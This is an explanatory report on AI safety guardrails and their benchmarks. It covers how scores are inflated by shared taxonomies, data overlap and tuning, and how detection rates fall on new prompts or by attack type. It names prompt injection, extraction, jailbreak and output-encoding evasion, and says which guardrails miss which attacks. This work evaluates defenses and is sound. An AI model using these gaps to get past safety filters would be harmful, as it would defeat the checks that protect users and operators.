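# AI safety defenses tuned to their own benchmarks

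## How safety defenses and their benchmarks are made

Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents add defenses to stop people from using these systems for fraud, malware, weapons or abuse. To build a defense, researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, label them, and train a model to tell the two apart or to decline the harmful ones. They then test it on a benchmark, which is a fixed, usually public set of labeled test items with a scoring rule. Good defenses now score above 90% on several of the best-known benchmarks. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a defense needs to know what that score predicts about threats its designers did not have in mind. That depends a good deal on how people build the defenses and the tests, and on how often they use the same material for both.

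### Guardrails and refusal training

A guardrail is a classifier, separate from the main model, that labels a prompt or an answer as allowed or forbidden. If it runs before the main model, it must infer the user's intent from the prompt alone, whereas a guardrail that runs afterwards can also use the answer. The developer decides what happens after a "forbidden" label, and typically the user gets a stock refusal instead of the answer.

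Refusal training changes the main model itself. Developers further train a chat model on harmful requests, paired with the responses they want, until it declines such requests on its own. The model doesn't output a separate verdict, so a tester has to read its answer to find out whether the defense worked.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes filtering as the most widely used defense in production. It also relays an argument from others against relying on filtering alone, which is that once an attacker gets the main model to cooperate, the model can encode its answer so that an output filter no longer detects it.

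The two defenses can be combined, because a guardrail can supply the training signal for refusals. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team rewarded a small chat model whenever their guardrail labelled its output safe. With that reward alone, the model's refusal rate in their test rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, which made it safe but nearly useless. A second reward, which penalised refusals and rewarded helpfulness, brought the rate down to 5.3%. Safety ratings for this second model varied by judge. WildGuard, another guardrail, rated 98.1% of its answers safe, while a large general-purpose model rated 86.5% safe. The team didn't use their own guardrail as a judge because they had trained the model to satisfy it.

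### The main guardrail families

Five families of openly available guardrails appear in most comparisons. All are language models that their makers trained further to give a short verdict.

The best-known safety classifier is Meta's Llama Guard. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, each call puts the prompt, and optionally the answer, into a template that lists 14 hazard categories from the industry consortium MLCommons. The model then returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the relevant categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists Llama Guard 4 as the latest version, a 12-billion-parameter model that handles images as well as text. Google's ShieldGemma comes in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

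IBM's Granite Guardian has been at version 4.1 since April 2026. The user picks a built-in criterion or writes one in plain language, and the model replies yes or no, according to Mozilla.ai's page *GraniteGuardian*. Built-in criteria include violence, social bias and jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safety controls. IBM warns that user-written criteria "require testing".

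WildGuard, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, makes three judgments at once: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal and whether the answer is harmful. Qwen3Guard, from 2025, adds a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. Its training set has 1.19 million samples, and it supports 119 languages. One variant checks an answer piece by piece while the main model is still writing it.

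### What the scores measure

Suppose a tester runs a guardrail on 1,000 prompts and gets these counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that the guardrail flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%. A guardrail that never flags anything would still reach 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 items are harmless. Accuracy can hide a lopsided defense in real comparisons too. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that Llama Guard 3 8B had an overall accuracy of 48.4%, but was right on 97.3% of harmless prompts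 and 21.8% of harmful ones.

Most guardrail papers report F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. In this example, precision is 80 of 125, or 64%, so F1 is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 71%. F1 depends heavily on the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts in the test set. If the set had 100 harmless prompts instead of 900, the same guardrail would flag only 5 of them, and F1 would rise to 86%. The HarmBench set that guardrail researchers commonly use has 239 harmful prompts and no harmless ones, so a guardrail that flags everything gets a perfect F1. The Qwen team's comparison reports an F1 of 60.6 for ShieldGemma 9B on that set, which corresponds to a detection rate of only 43%.

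AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures how well the classifier ranks items, so it doesn't depend on the threshold the user picks for counting a score as "forbidden". If the guardrail in the table gave only yes-or-no verdicts, its AUC would be 0.875, with ties counted as half.

Attack success rate applies to the whole system. Say the guardrail stops 80 of the 100 harmful requests and the main model, thanks to refusal training, declines 14 of the 20 that get past. Six harmful answers remain, and the attack success rate is 6%. Mazeika and colleagues write it as

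ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are attempts to bring about a harmful behaviour y, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to one attempt, and c is 1 if a judge counts that answer as a success and 0 if not.

The judge is usually another model, and it makes mistakes. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 examples. The judge that agreed most often with the experts wrongly counted 11.6% of the harmless examples as successful attacks and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. At those error rates, a true attack success rate of 6% would be measured as about 17%. The distortion is probably smaller where most answers are plain refusals, which are easy to judge, but small differences between low attack success rates still mean little.

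### One category, from list to score

*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes its data in enough detail for an outsider to follow a single category, such as fraud, from start to finish.

The team began with a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories that they used to build both their training and their test data. Drawing on an earlier survey of language-model risks, they chose 13 subcategories, including "Fraud & Assisting Illegal Activities", and listed narrower topics for each by hand. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a topic and the definition of its subcategory, had it write requests that a model should refuse, and removed near-copies. They also turned some of these plain requests into adversarial ones, using tactics they had extracted from real conversations.

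This produced 2,280 fraud prompts for training and 60 for testing, all split from the same synthetic data. Removing near-copies makes it less likely that a test prompt repeats a training prompt almost word for word, but it cannot add kinds of fraud missing from the topic list.

Three annotators then labelled each test item independently, and the majority label was used. Their agreement on whether a prompt was harmful was moderate (a Fleiss kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The team also ran GPT-4 over the test set and manually inspected the cases where it disagreed with the annotators. People from outside therefore had real influence over the labels, but they did not help choose which frauds the test contains.

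The published result is an F1 of 88.9 for harmful prompts, pooled across all categories. Fraud makes up 7 or 8% of the harmful test prompts, so a guardrail that missed all 60 fraud prompts would lose at most 8 points of detection rate. Readers could not tell from the pooled score that the missed prompts were about fraud.

WildGuard's most striking result also came from a test closely related to its training data. Using WildGuard as a filter cut the attack success rate against a chat model from 79.8% to 2.4%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0 to 0.4%. The attacks came from the validation set of WildJailbreak, a dataset from the same research project that supplied the method for writing WildGuard's adversarial training prompts. Meta similarly aligned Llama Guard 3 with the MLCommons taxonomy and then evaluated it on that taxonomy with an internal test, according to the model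 description on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page.

This overlap is reasonable because a defense has to follow some policy, meaning written rules about which content to block, and a test based on a different policy will penalize it for following its own. Rao and colleagues warn that other developers' guardrails may do worse on their test for this reason. But a test that matches the policy perfectly also tests what the designers had already thought of.

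### The standard test sets

AdvBench, which Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023 with a paper on automated attacks, has 520 requests, but many are so similar that a model that refuses them all has passed far fewer than 520 separate tests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared each request with all the others and found that about 11% were unique at a similarity threshold of 0.85. In an equally large sample from a mathematics dataset, nearly 94% were unique.

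HarmBench has 510 items, 110 of which involve images. The items were written using a GPT-4 summary of the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI as a guide. The 200 "standard" items are modelled on AdvBench and on data from a 2023 competition. The other text items are of newer types: 100 concern copyright, and 100 include a passage of context that makes the request specific. HarmBench sets aside 100 items for development and forbids tuning on the other 410.

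JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Of these, 18% come from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and the competition before it. Its most useful feature is that it pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. One harmful request is for a business model for a sham charity, and the harmless one is for a description of businesses that have misused donations. A defense that reacts only to the topic will block both. Declining or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal.

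WildGuardTest, the test set from the fraud example, has 1,725 pairs of prompts and answers, and nearly half of its prompts are adversarial.

A benchmark can be less closely tied to the defenses it tests when outsiders build it. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets with a public leaderboard. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 8B ranks first with an average F1 of 86.4, and Llama Guard 3 8B scores 78.3. According to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the IBM team had not tested on some of these benchmarks before, which makes the result more credible. But 35 of the 40 datasets were already in circulation.

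### Four ways a defense becomes tuned to a benchmark

None of the four requires bad faith, and a careful team can fall into all of them.

A shared taxonomy is the hardest to avoid. Rao and colleagues write that their categories and topics cover those of the existing benchmarks, "leading to strong performances on these existing benchmarks". If a harm is missing from the taxonomy, it is missing from both the training data and the test, so the score doesn't measure whether the defense can handle it.

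A defense is more closely tied to its benchmark when the two share data. Many guardrail datasets go back to hh-rlhf, a collection of conversations that Anthropic published. IBM used samples from it to train Granite Guardian. Rao and colleagues trained on some of its prompts and then tested on two benchmarks, Aegis and BeaverTails, that draw on the same collection. Sharing a source can raise scores even if no test items are in the training data, because prompts from one source resemble each other in style and subject. Leakage is worse, because the test items themselves get into the training data, perhaps through a derived dataset whose origins nobody checked.

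Choosing a defense by its test score inflates the reported result even when the data are clean. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a guardrail on the same 100 harmful prompts, and each version has a true detection rate of 80%. The scores will have a standard error of 4 points from chance alone, and if the versions err independently, the best one will score about 87%. It is not unusual for a developer to keep that version and report its score.

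The Qwen team's Qwen3Guard can treat "controversial" items as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), and its reported average uses whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this average is 90.0 across seven English prompt benchmarks. Using one mode throughout would give 86.2 for strict or 86.3 for loose, both below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival with no choice of modes. The team discloses the method and defends having two modes because benchmarks follow stricter or looser policies. That is a fair point about policies, but a company deploying the guardrail must pick a mode before it knows the right answers.

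Training against a fixed attack list is the last of the four. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to refuse under GCG, an automated attack that repeatedly adjusts a prompt to make a harmful answer more likely. GCG's success rate against their model was 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The training helped less against attacks that work differently, including some in which a second language model writes the prompt. The attack prompts kept changing during training, but the type of attack was fixed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) counts HarmBench's close link between attacks and defenses as a strength for repeated rounds of safety training. The link does help with such training, but it also makes the final score a weaker guide to how well a model resists attacks from outside the benchmark.

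An outsider usually cannot tell from a score which of these affected it. Young found that guardrails did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones, but says such a drop cannot prove that test data leaked. The cause could also be overfitting to a style of prompt, or distribution shift, which is a systematic difference between the data a defense was built on and the data it encounters in use. Spam and malware researchers had to deal with distribution shift long before. For someone choosing a defense, the size of the drop matters more than its cause, and measuring it requires test items that were not used to build the defense.

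## Compare what the benchmark covers with what the defense must stop

A buyer can find the largest gaps in a benchmark before anyone writes new test items. They can list the threats that the intended use brings, then check whether each one appears in the defense's policy, its training data categories and the test's categories. If a threat is missing from the policy, the designers never set out to stop it. If it is in the policy but missing from the training data, the defense has to generalise from other harms, which sometimes works. If it is missing from the test, the score doesn't measure how well the defense stops it.

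### A map for an email agent

A company might use an agent to read its incoming email, look up orders and send replies. An ordinary chatbot gets its text from the user, but this agent also takes in text from anyone who emails the company and from the programs it uses to look up orders. An attacker can plant instructions to the agent in an email or in a program's output, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Attackers may also try to make the agent reveal its hidden instructions or a password in them (an extraction attack).

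Suppose the company wants to protect the agent with two Meta guardrails, Llama Guard 3 8B and the much smaller Prompt Guard 2. According to Mozilla.ai's page *Prompt Guard*, Prompt Guard 2 checks prompts for explicit jailbreak and injection attempts but does not check answers. Llama Guard's policy, training and test can share one column because Meta used the same 14 MLCommons categories for all three. The categories range from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse, according to Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page, and none covers instructions hidden in other people's text.

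The map also needs public datasets with suitable test items. LLMail and BIPIA contain injections inside emails, InjecAgent has them in the output of lookups and other tools, and Mosscap collects attempts to extract a password. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains test items based on the rules of particular sectors.

| Threat to the email agent | Llama Guard 3: policy, training and test | Prompt Guard 2: stated task | Public test data |
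|---|---|---|---|
| An employee asks for help with fraud or another harm | Covered | Gap | AdvBench, HarmBench |
| An employee words such a request as a jailbreak | Only the underlying harm | Covered | WildJailbreak |
| An incoming email contains instructions to the agent | Gap | Covered if explicit | LLMail, BIPIA |
| A lookup returns text with instructions to the agent | Gap | Unclear | InjecAgent |
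| Someone tries to extract a password | Gap | Covered if explicit | Mosscap |
| The agent breaks a rule of the company's sector | Partly covered | Gap | GuardSet-X, from Kang and colleagues |

Outsiders pose the greatest risk to the agent, and Llama Guard's categories don't address that risk. A company that relied on AdvBench and HarmBench would mainly test against an employee who openly asks for something harmful.

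### Detection by type of attack

How much such gaps matter is clear from a comparison by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran both guardrails on public datasets and grouped the detection rates by type of attack:

| | Llama Guard 3 8B | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 36.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 48.5% |
| Indirect injections | 27.4% | 37.3% |
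| Extraction attempts | 15.2% | 100% |
| Attacks in tool-call data | Not run | Not run |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 3.0% | 0.4% |

The mix of attacks in a test can therefore decide which guardrail looks better. Suppose 60% of the attacks on the email agent are indirect injections, 20% are jailbreaks, 10% are plain harmful requests and 10% are extraction attempts. Llama Guard would detect about 33% of them (0.6 × 27.4 + 0.2 × 28.9 + 0.1 × 97.4 + 0.1 × 15.2), and Prompt Guard 2 about 46%. On a benchmark with 80% plain requests and 20% jailbreaks, the same detection rates would give Llama Guard 84% and Prompt Guard 2 39%. A buyer who went by that benchmark would choose the weaker guardrail for this agent.

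Running both guardrails would help, but at least 35% of the indirect injections would still get past them. Together they would stop 64.7% (27.4% + 37.3%) if they caught entirely different injections, and only 37.3% if Prompt Guard 2 caught everything that Llama Guard did.

Prompt Guard 2's perfect score on extraction may not hold for other secrets or instructions, because all of the roughly 10,000 attempts target a chatbot with the same system prompt and password.

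A product's name is also a poor guide to its coverage. ProtectAI trained its Guard v2 specifically to detect prompt injections, but it caught 8% of the indirect ones in Fomin's test. A similar detector from Deepset caught nearly all of them but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

Fomin also trained a detector on a language model's internal activations and tested it on datasets left out of training. With its threshold set to match Llama Guard's false-positive rate, the detector caught 60.4% of indirect injections and 63.9% of plain harmful requests. At Prompt Guard 2's much lower false-positive rate, it caught 20.5% of indirect injections, fewer than Prompt Guard 2 did.

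### Why the tool-call results are missing

When an agent uses a tool, the conversation includes a description of the tool, the model's call and a separate message with the result. Llama Guard's template accepts only alternating user and assistant messages, so it has no place for the tool's result. Prompt Guard 2 takes plain text and cannot process the tool descriptions. Fomin therefore left both guardrails out of the tool-call comparison. Developers could paste a result's text into Prompt Guard 2 as if it were a prompt, but they would have to measure for themselves how well that works.

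The problem extends to email. Fomin's test presented messages as ordinary prompt text, but a real agent would usually fetch them through a tool. The 27.4% and 37.3% figures therefore come from a simpler setting than the one the company has in mind.

To test a guardrail that accepts tool calls, the company could use complete records of agent runs, such as those in *ATBench* (2026). Two reviewers checked each run and its labels, and a third settled disagreements. They changed the safe-or-unsafe label of 5 runs but made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk or the way the agent failed. Scores by category, which a coverage map needs, therefore likely depend on less reliable labels than the pooled score does.

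### Rules of particular sectors

A general list of harms also leaves out rules specific to one line of work, such as those on insider trading or student records. To build GuardSet-X, Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents from eight domains and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. They had language models with weak safety training write requests that break a given rule, then had a model turn these into harmless requests on the same topic. GuardSet-X has more than 100,000 items. It is also called Poly-Guard, but is unrelated to the PolyGuard guardrail in the Qwen team's comparison.

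The team ran 19 guardrails on it. These are the detection rates of three of them:

| Source of the rules | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | Granite Guardian 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media (messaging) | 54.8% | 85.1% | 81.6% |
| EU AI Act | 3.8% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 3.4% | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| Human resources (service companies) | 23.7% | 72.3% | 89.1% |
| Finance | 60.6% | 77.1% | 86.0% |
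| Law | 65.8% | 63.8% | 74.3% |
| Education | 23.1% | 65.2% | 84.4% |
| Code generation | 29.0% | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 75.9% | 86.2% | 90.0% |

Llama Guard 4 would be a very poor choice for an agent that handles Europeans' personal data, though it would look reasonable to someone who had seen only the cybersecurity figure. Even its 65.8% on law overstates how well it does. The F1 of 56.6 implies that only about half of the items it flagged were harmful. Half of the items in the set are harmful, so flagging at random would do as well.

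Averages also hide gaps within a domain. On rules from Instagram, the average F1 across all the guardrails was 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Misrepresentation is probably the greater worry for an agent that sends email in a company's name.

A new version of a guardrail can do worse on some categories while improving on others. Between Llama Guard 1 and Llama Guard 4, F1 on Instagram's misinformation rules rose from 0.045 to 0.692. On hate speech, F1 peaked at 0.777 with Llama Guard 3 and fell to 0.734 with Llama Guard 4. A company that upgrades should redo the comparison, at least for the categories it cares about most.

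Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of GuardSet-X's policies come from Western institutions and global platforms. Language models wrote the items, so real requests may look different. If Llama Guard 4 scores very low, it may be failing to recognise content it should block, or its policy may not forbid that content. For example, the EU AI Act items include subliminal manipulation, which has no entry among the 14 MLCommons categories.

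### Stricter and looser policies

Even policies that cover the same subject can prohibit different content. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a guardrail trained under one policy has to apply another. Its test, SafeEditBench, has about 60 pairs of images, each with a harmful image and a copy edited to remove the harmful content, for instance by replacing a weapon with a camera. People labelled every image under five policies written by Google's Gemini. The loosest policy allows every image, while the strictest forbids even a kiss and classifies 59% of the images as unsafe.

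The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on one policy at a time. After training on the loosest policy, the model called every image safe. It scored 100 on that policy, where the score is accuracy, and an F1 of 0 on each of the others.

Training on the strictest policy is the more informative case:

| Policy used in the test | Before training | After training on the strictest policy |
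|---|---|---|
| 1 (loosest; accuracy) | 47.5 | 40.7 |
| 2 (F1) | 20.6 | 19.2 |
| 3 (F1) | 37.4 | 41.0 |
| 4 (F1) | 70.9 | 73.0 |
| 5 (strictest; F1) | 70.3 | 84.4 |

In Piao and colleagues' results, the model improved mostly on the policy it was trained on. It gained 14 points on that policy, the strictest, while its scores on the others moved by between −7 and +4. Piao and colleagues describe severe drops on the two loosest policies, but the model already did poorly on those before training. A guardrail that flagged every image would score about 74, so the 84.4 is also less impressive than it looks.

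The image guardrail QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on its own project's benchmark but averaged 32.8 across the five policies of SafeEditBench. The images in SafeEditBench come from that same project's test set, so unfamiliar subjects can't explain much of the difference, though the edited copies of those images may explain some of it. Some of the policies are also deliberately odd, and an ordinary change of policy would probably lower the score less.

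### Misses that the policy allows

Text benchmarks have the same problem, because their labels may follow a different policy from the guardrail's. In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 91.4 on Aegis, an NVIDIA benchmark, and 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. In loose mode, it scores 76.0 and 81.3. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that prompt benchmarks differ so much because some allow borderline prompts, assuming the main model will answer them safely, while others treat them as harmful so that a filter can stop them early.

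A tester can measure how much this matters by having reviewers check the missed prompts against the guardrail's policy. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts labelled harmful, and a guardrail flags 700 of them. The reviewers find that the policy allows 200 of the 300 missed prompts. Raw detection is 700 / 1,000, or 70%. In-policy detection, which excludes those 200 prompts, is 700 / 800, or 87.5%.

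That second figure assumes that the policy forbids all 700 flagged prompts. If the reviewers check only the misses, each lenient judgment raises the score and no judgment can lower it. They should also check the flagged prompts, ideally without knowing the guardrail's verdicts. If the policy also allows 200 of the flagged prompts, in-policy detection would be 500 / 600, or 83%, and the guardrail would have raised 200 false alarms.

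A buyer has good reason to care about the 70%, because 300 of the 1,000 prompts reach the main model whatever the policy permits. If the agent then helps defraud someone, that person is harmed just as much even if the guardrail followed its rules.

The designer's case for the 87.5% is also strong. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthcare startup that wants to allow general wellness explanations but refuse diagnostic prescriptions. If a benchmark labels all medical advice as harmful, a guardrail that follows the startup's policy perfectly will lose points. It is fair to judge a designer only on the stated task, provided the designer stated it before the test. Otherwise, the easiest way to improve in-policy detection is to drop the hard categories from the policy.

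Testers should report both figures because they measure different things and point to different fixes. The buyer needs a broader policy or a second defense to stop the 200 prompts that the policy allows. The other 100 are failures at the stated task, so stopping them requires a better classifier.

Some apparent misses are errors in the benchmark. BeaverTails, a widely used set of questions and answers with safety labels, has 33,396 rows in its classification release but only 11,088 distinct question-answer pairs, according to *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026). For 3,075 of those pairs (28%), the copies have conflicting labels, so no guardrail can agree with all of them.

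## Compare scores on public prompts and newly written ones

A benchmark that covers every threat on the buyer's list can still overstate how well a defense works, because its prompts are public and the designers may have trained or tuned the defense on them. The most direct check is to write new prompts of the same kind, keep them private and run the defense on both sets. The transfer gap is the score on the public prompts minus the score on the new ones, using the same measure for both.

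Besides leakage and overfitting, a gap may arise because the new prompts are harder or because the new set contains a different share of harmless prompts. The tester introduces these differences and can mostly prevent them by writing the new prompts carefully.

### How to write a private test set

The best example to copy comes from arithmetic. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models had partly memorised GSM8k, a public set of school arithmetic problems, by commissioning a private set of 1,205 similar problems. Human annotators wrote them without help from a language model, each after seeing three GSM8k problems of the intended difficulty. Other annotators then solved every problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any where their answer differed from the writer's.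 This left 1,419 of the 2,108 drafts.

The team also checked that the two sets matched. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved about as many new problems as old ones. Two language models that came out before GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets. The worst of the newer models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the strongest scored almost the same on both sets.

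The people who write new prompts to test a guardrail should be neither its designers nor people who hope to see it fail. They need the policy, the category and a few public items as examples. They shouldn't see the guardrail's verdicts while they write, or they will drift towards prompts it misses. Other people should then label the prompts against the written policy, without knowing which label the writer intended. The labelers will disagree more often than people solving arithmetic problems do, and the tester should settle or drop the disputed items before running any guardrail.

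Keeping the set private takes some planning. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the MLCommons safety benchmark of the same name, which has a hidden prompt set and a practice set. Testing a company's model over the internet means sending the company the prompts, so Zhang and colleagues held back some finished problems in case the others leaked. They also committed to a date for publishing everything.

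Developers can run a similar check in-house. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, reserved a test set before they developed their Russian and English guardrail, and ran the finished model on it once. The guardrail wrongly flagged 40 of 71 harmless replies (56%), compared with 4% and 19% on two sets that had influenced development. The replies were in-character continuations of role-play, so their unusual style may explain much of the difference. Still, the developers' usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

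### Size and mix

The 95% margin of error on a detection rate is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of harmful prompts. At a rate of 80%, 100 harmful prompts give a margin of 8 points and 400 give a margin of 4. Comparing two sets takes more prompts, because both scores are uncertain. A tester needs about 200 harmful prompts in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%, and about 680 in each set for a drop from 90% to 85%.

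These numbers apply to each category the tester wants to judge separately. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) tested a Polish guardrail on a set in which one category had only four harmful examples. The margin of error on the average F1 across categories was about 0.15, too wide to distinguish most competing products.

As with the HarmBench set, a guardrail can score well on that Polish set by flagging everything. About 97% of the Polish prompts count as crime, so a classifier that flags every prompt as crime and nothing else gets a pooled F1 of 0.910, compared with 0.927 for the team's guardrail.

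A private set needs enough harmless prompts to measure the false-positive rate. If the tester compares accuracy or F1, the private set also needs the same proportion of harmless prompts as the public set. Detection and false-positive rates don't depend on that proportion, so reporting them separately is safer.

### Young's 145 new prompts

Young tested ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The public prompts came from JailbreakBench, two collections of jailbreaks and a set of ordinary conversations. Many of the new ones put a harmful aim in a plausible setting, such as academic research or a corporate security test. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard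 where new attacks are likely.

But the two sets have very different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. Judging by the paper's totals, the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guardrail that never flagged anything would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, a drop of almost 32 points even though its behaviour hadn't changed. One that flagged everything would appear to improve by the same amount.

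Young also reports each guardrail's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, so a reader can work out how much of each gap the mix explains. If Llama Guard 3 8B's 21.8% on harmful prompts and 97.3% on harmless ones held equally on both sets, its accuracy would be:

- public: (800 × 21.8% + 500 × 97.3%) / 1,300 = 50.8%
- new: (135 × 21.8% + 10 × 97.3%) / 145 = 27.0%

The reported figures are 51.1% and 24.8%, so the mix accounts for nearly all of the gap. For Qwen3Guard, the same calculation gives 85.5% and 82.6%, so the mix accounts for only about 3 points of its 57-point gap.

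The published figures also put limits on the detection rates themselves. Qwen3Guard was right on 49 of the 145 new prompts. At most 10 of those 49 were harmless, so it detected between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29–36%. Across both sets it detected 82.0% of 935 harmful prompts, about 767, which leaves 718 to 728 of the 800 public ones, or 90–91%. The last two columns of this table give these ranges for the nine guardrails in Young's comparison of public and new prompts:

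| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Reported gap (points) | Gap from mix alone (points) | Detection, public | Detection, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 2.9 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 4.4 | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 14.2 | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 15.6 | 47–49% | 22–30% |
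| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 3.4 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 20.1 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 23.8 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 2.1 | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 5.0 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Five of the nine models had detection rates at least 17 points lower on the new harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B showed no sign of a drop. The differences for the other two are too small to show whether detection fell, since Young puts the margin of error on the new set at 8.2 points.

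A small gap alone is not a good reason to choose a model. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B detected about half of the harmful prompts in either set and failed on a third of the harmless ones. Young writes elsewhere that it allowed only 12.5% of harmful prompts. Since it detected 49.9%, it must have given no usable verdict on more than a third of them. In some cases it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. The newer Granite Guardian 3.3 8B detected about as many new attacks and classified 88% of harmless prompts correctly, so it is the better choice even though its gap is nearly six times as large.

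The paper's description of its data contains an error that could have distorted this re-analysis. The five sources add up to 1,545 prompts, but the stated total is 1,445, and the difference is 100 harmless prompts. The stated total is probably correct, because Llama Guard 3 8B's overall accuracy of 48.4% follows from its two separate rates if there were 510 harmless prompts, but would be almost 52% if there were 610.

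### Were the new prompts harmful?

The people who ran the study also wrote the new prompts, and Young acknowledges that this may have favoured styles of attack they expected to work. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on the labels (a kappa of 0.89), but this doesn't show that the guardrails' policies forbid the same things.

Some of the published examples look harmless out of context. In one, a user asks which household chemicals people should never mix. In another, a customer asks for a late refund because their grandmother has died. A shop's customer-service agent might need to resist the refund request, but it doesn't clearly fall under a general list of harms such as violence, fraud or weapons, so a guardrail that let it through may have worked as intended.

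Many labels would have to be wrong to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, though. If reviewers decided that its policy allows 45 of the 135 prompts, and it had flagged none of those 45, it would have detected at most 49 of the remaining 90, or 54%. To raise detection to the 90% it reached on public prompts, reviewers would have to remove about 80 of the 135. The drop is very probably real, but its size depends on labels that outsiders can't check, because Young withheld the full set to prevent misuse.

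### A perfect score followed by a zero

Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report a still more extreme result in *GuardNet*. They built a small detector for prompt injections and jailbreaks and compared it with others. One of these, protectai-v2, had an F1 of 1.000 on the team's own 50-item test and 0.000 on JailbreakBench's 200 requests, which they take as evidence of memorisation.

It is weak evidence of memorisation, mainly because the two tests pose different tasks. The 50 items include injections and jailbreaks, whereas the JailbreakBench items are plain requests, half of them harmful. A flawless injection detector of the kind ProtectAI makes would let all of those plain requests through and score zero. A buyer who needs to stop such requests should therefore choose a different tool. The ProtectAI detector's poor result on indirect injections in Fomin's comparison is more damaging,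 because detecting those is its job.

The evidence of overlap is also weak. A language model wrote the 50 items, and Neves and colleagues declare a partial leak because that model may have reproduced publicly known attack patterns. They don't report searching ProtectAI's training data.

The detector's F1 of 0 is odd, because the team says it chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest F1. Flagging all 200 prompts, 100 harmful and 100 harmless, gives an F1 of 0.667, so a full search over thresholds could not have ended at 0. The search probably never went low enough to reach this detector's scores. The detector's AUC of 0.600, slightly better than guessing, is a fairer summary. GuardNet's F1 of 0.714 on these prompts also looks less impressive, since it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones.

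### Searching for leaked test items

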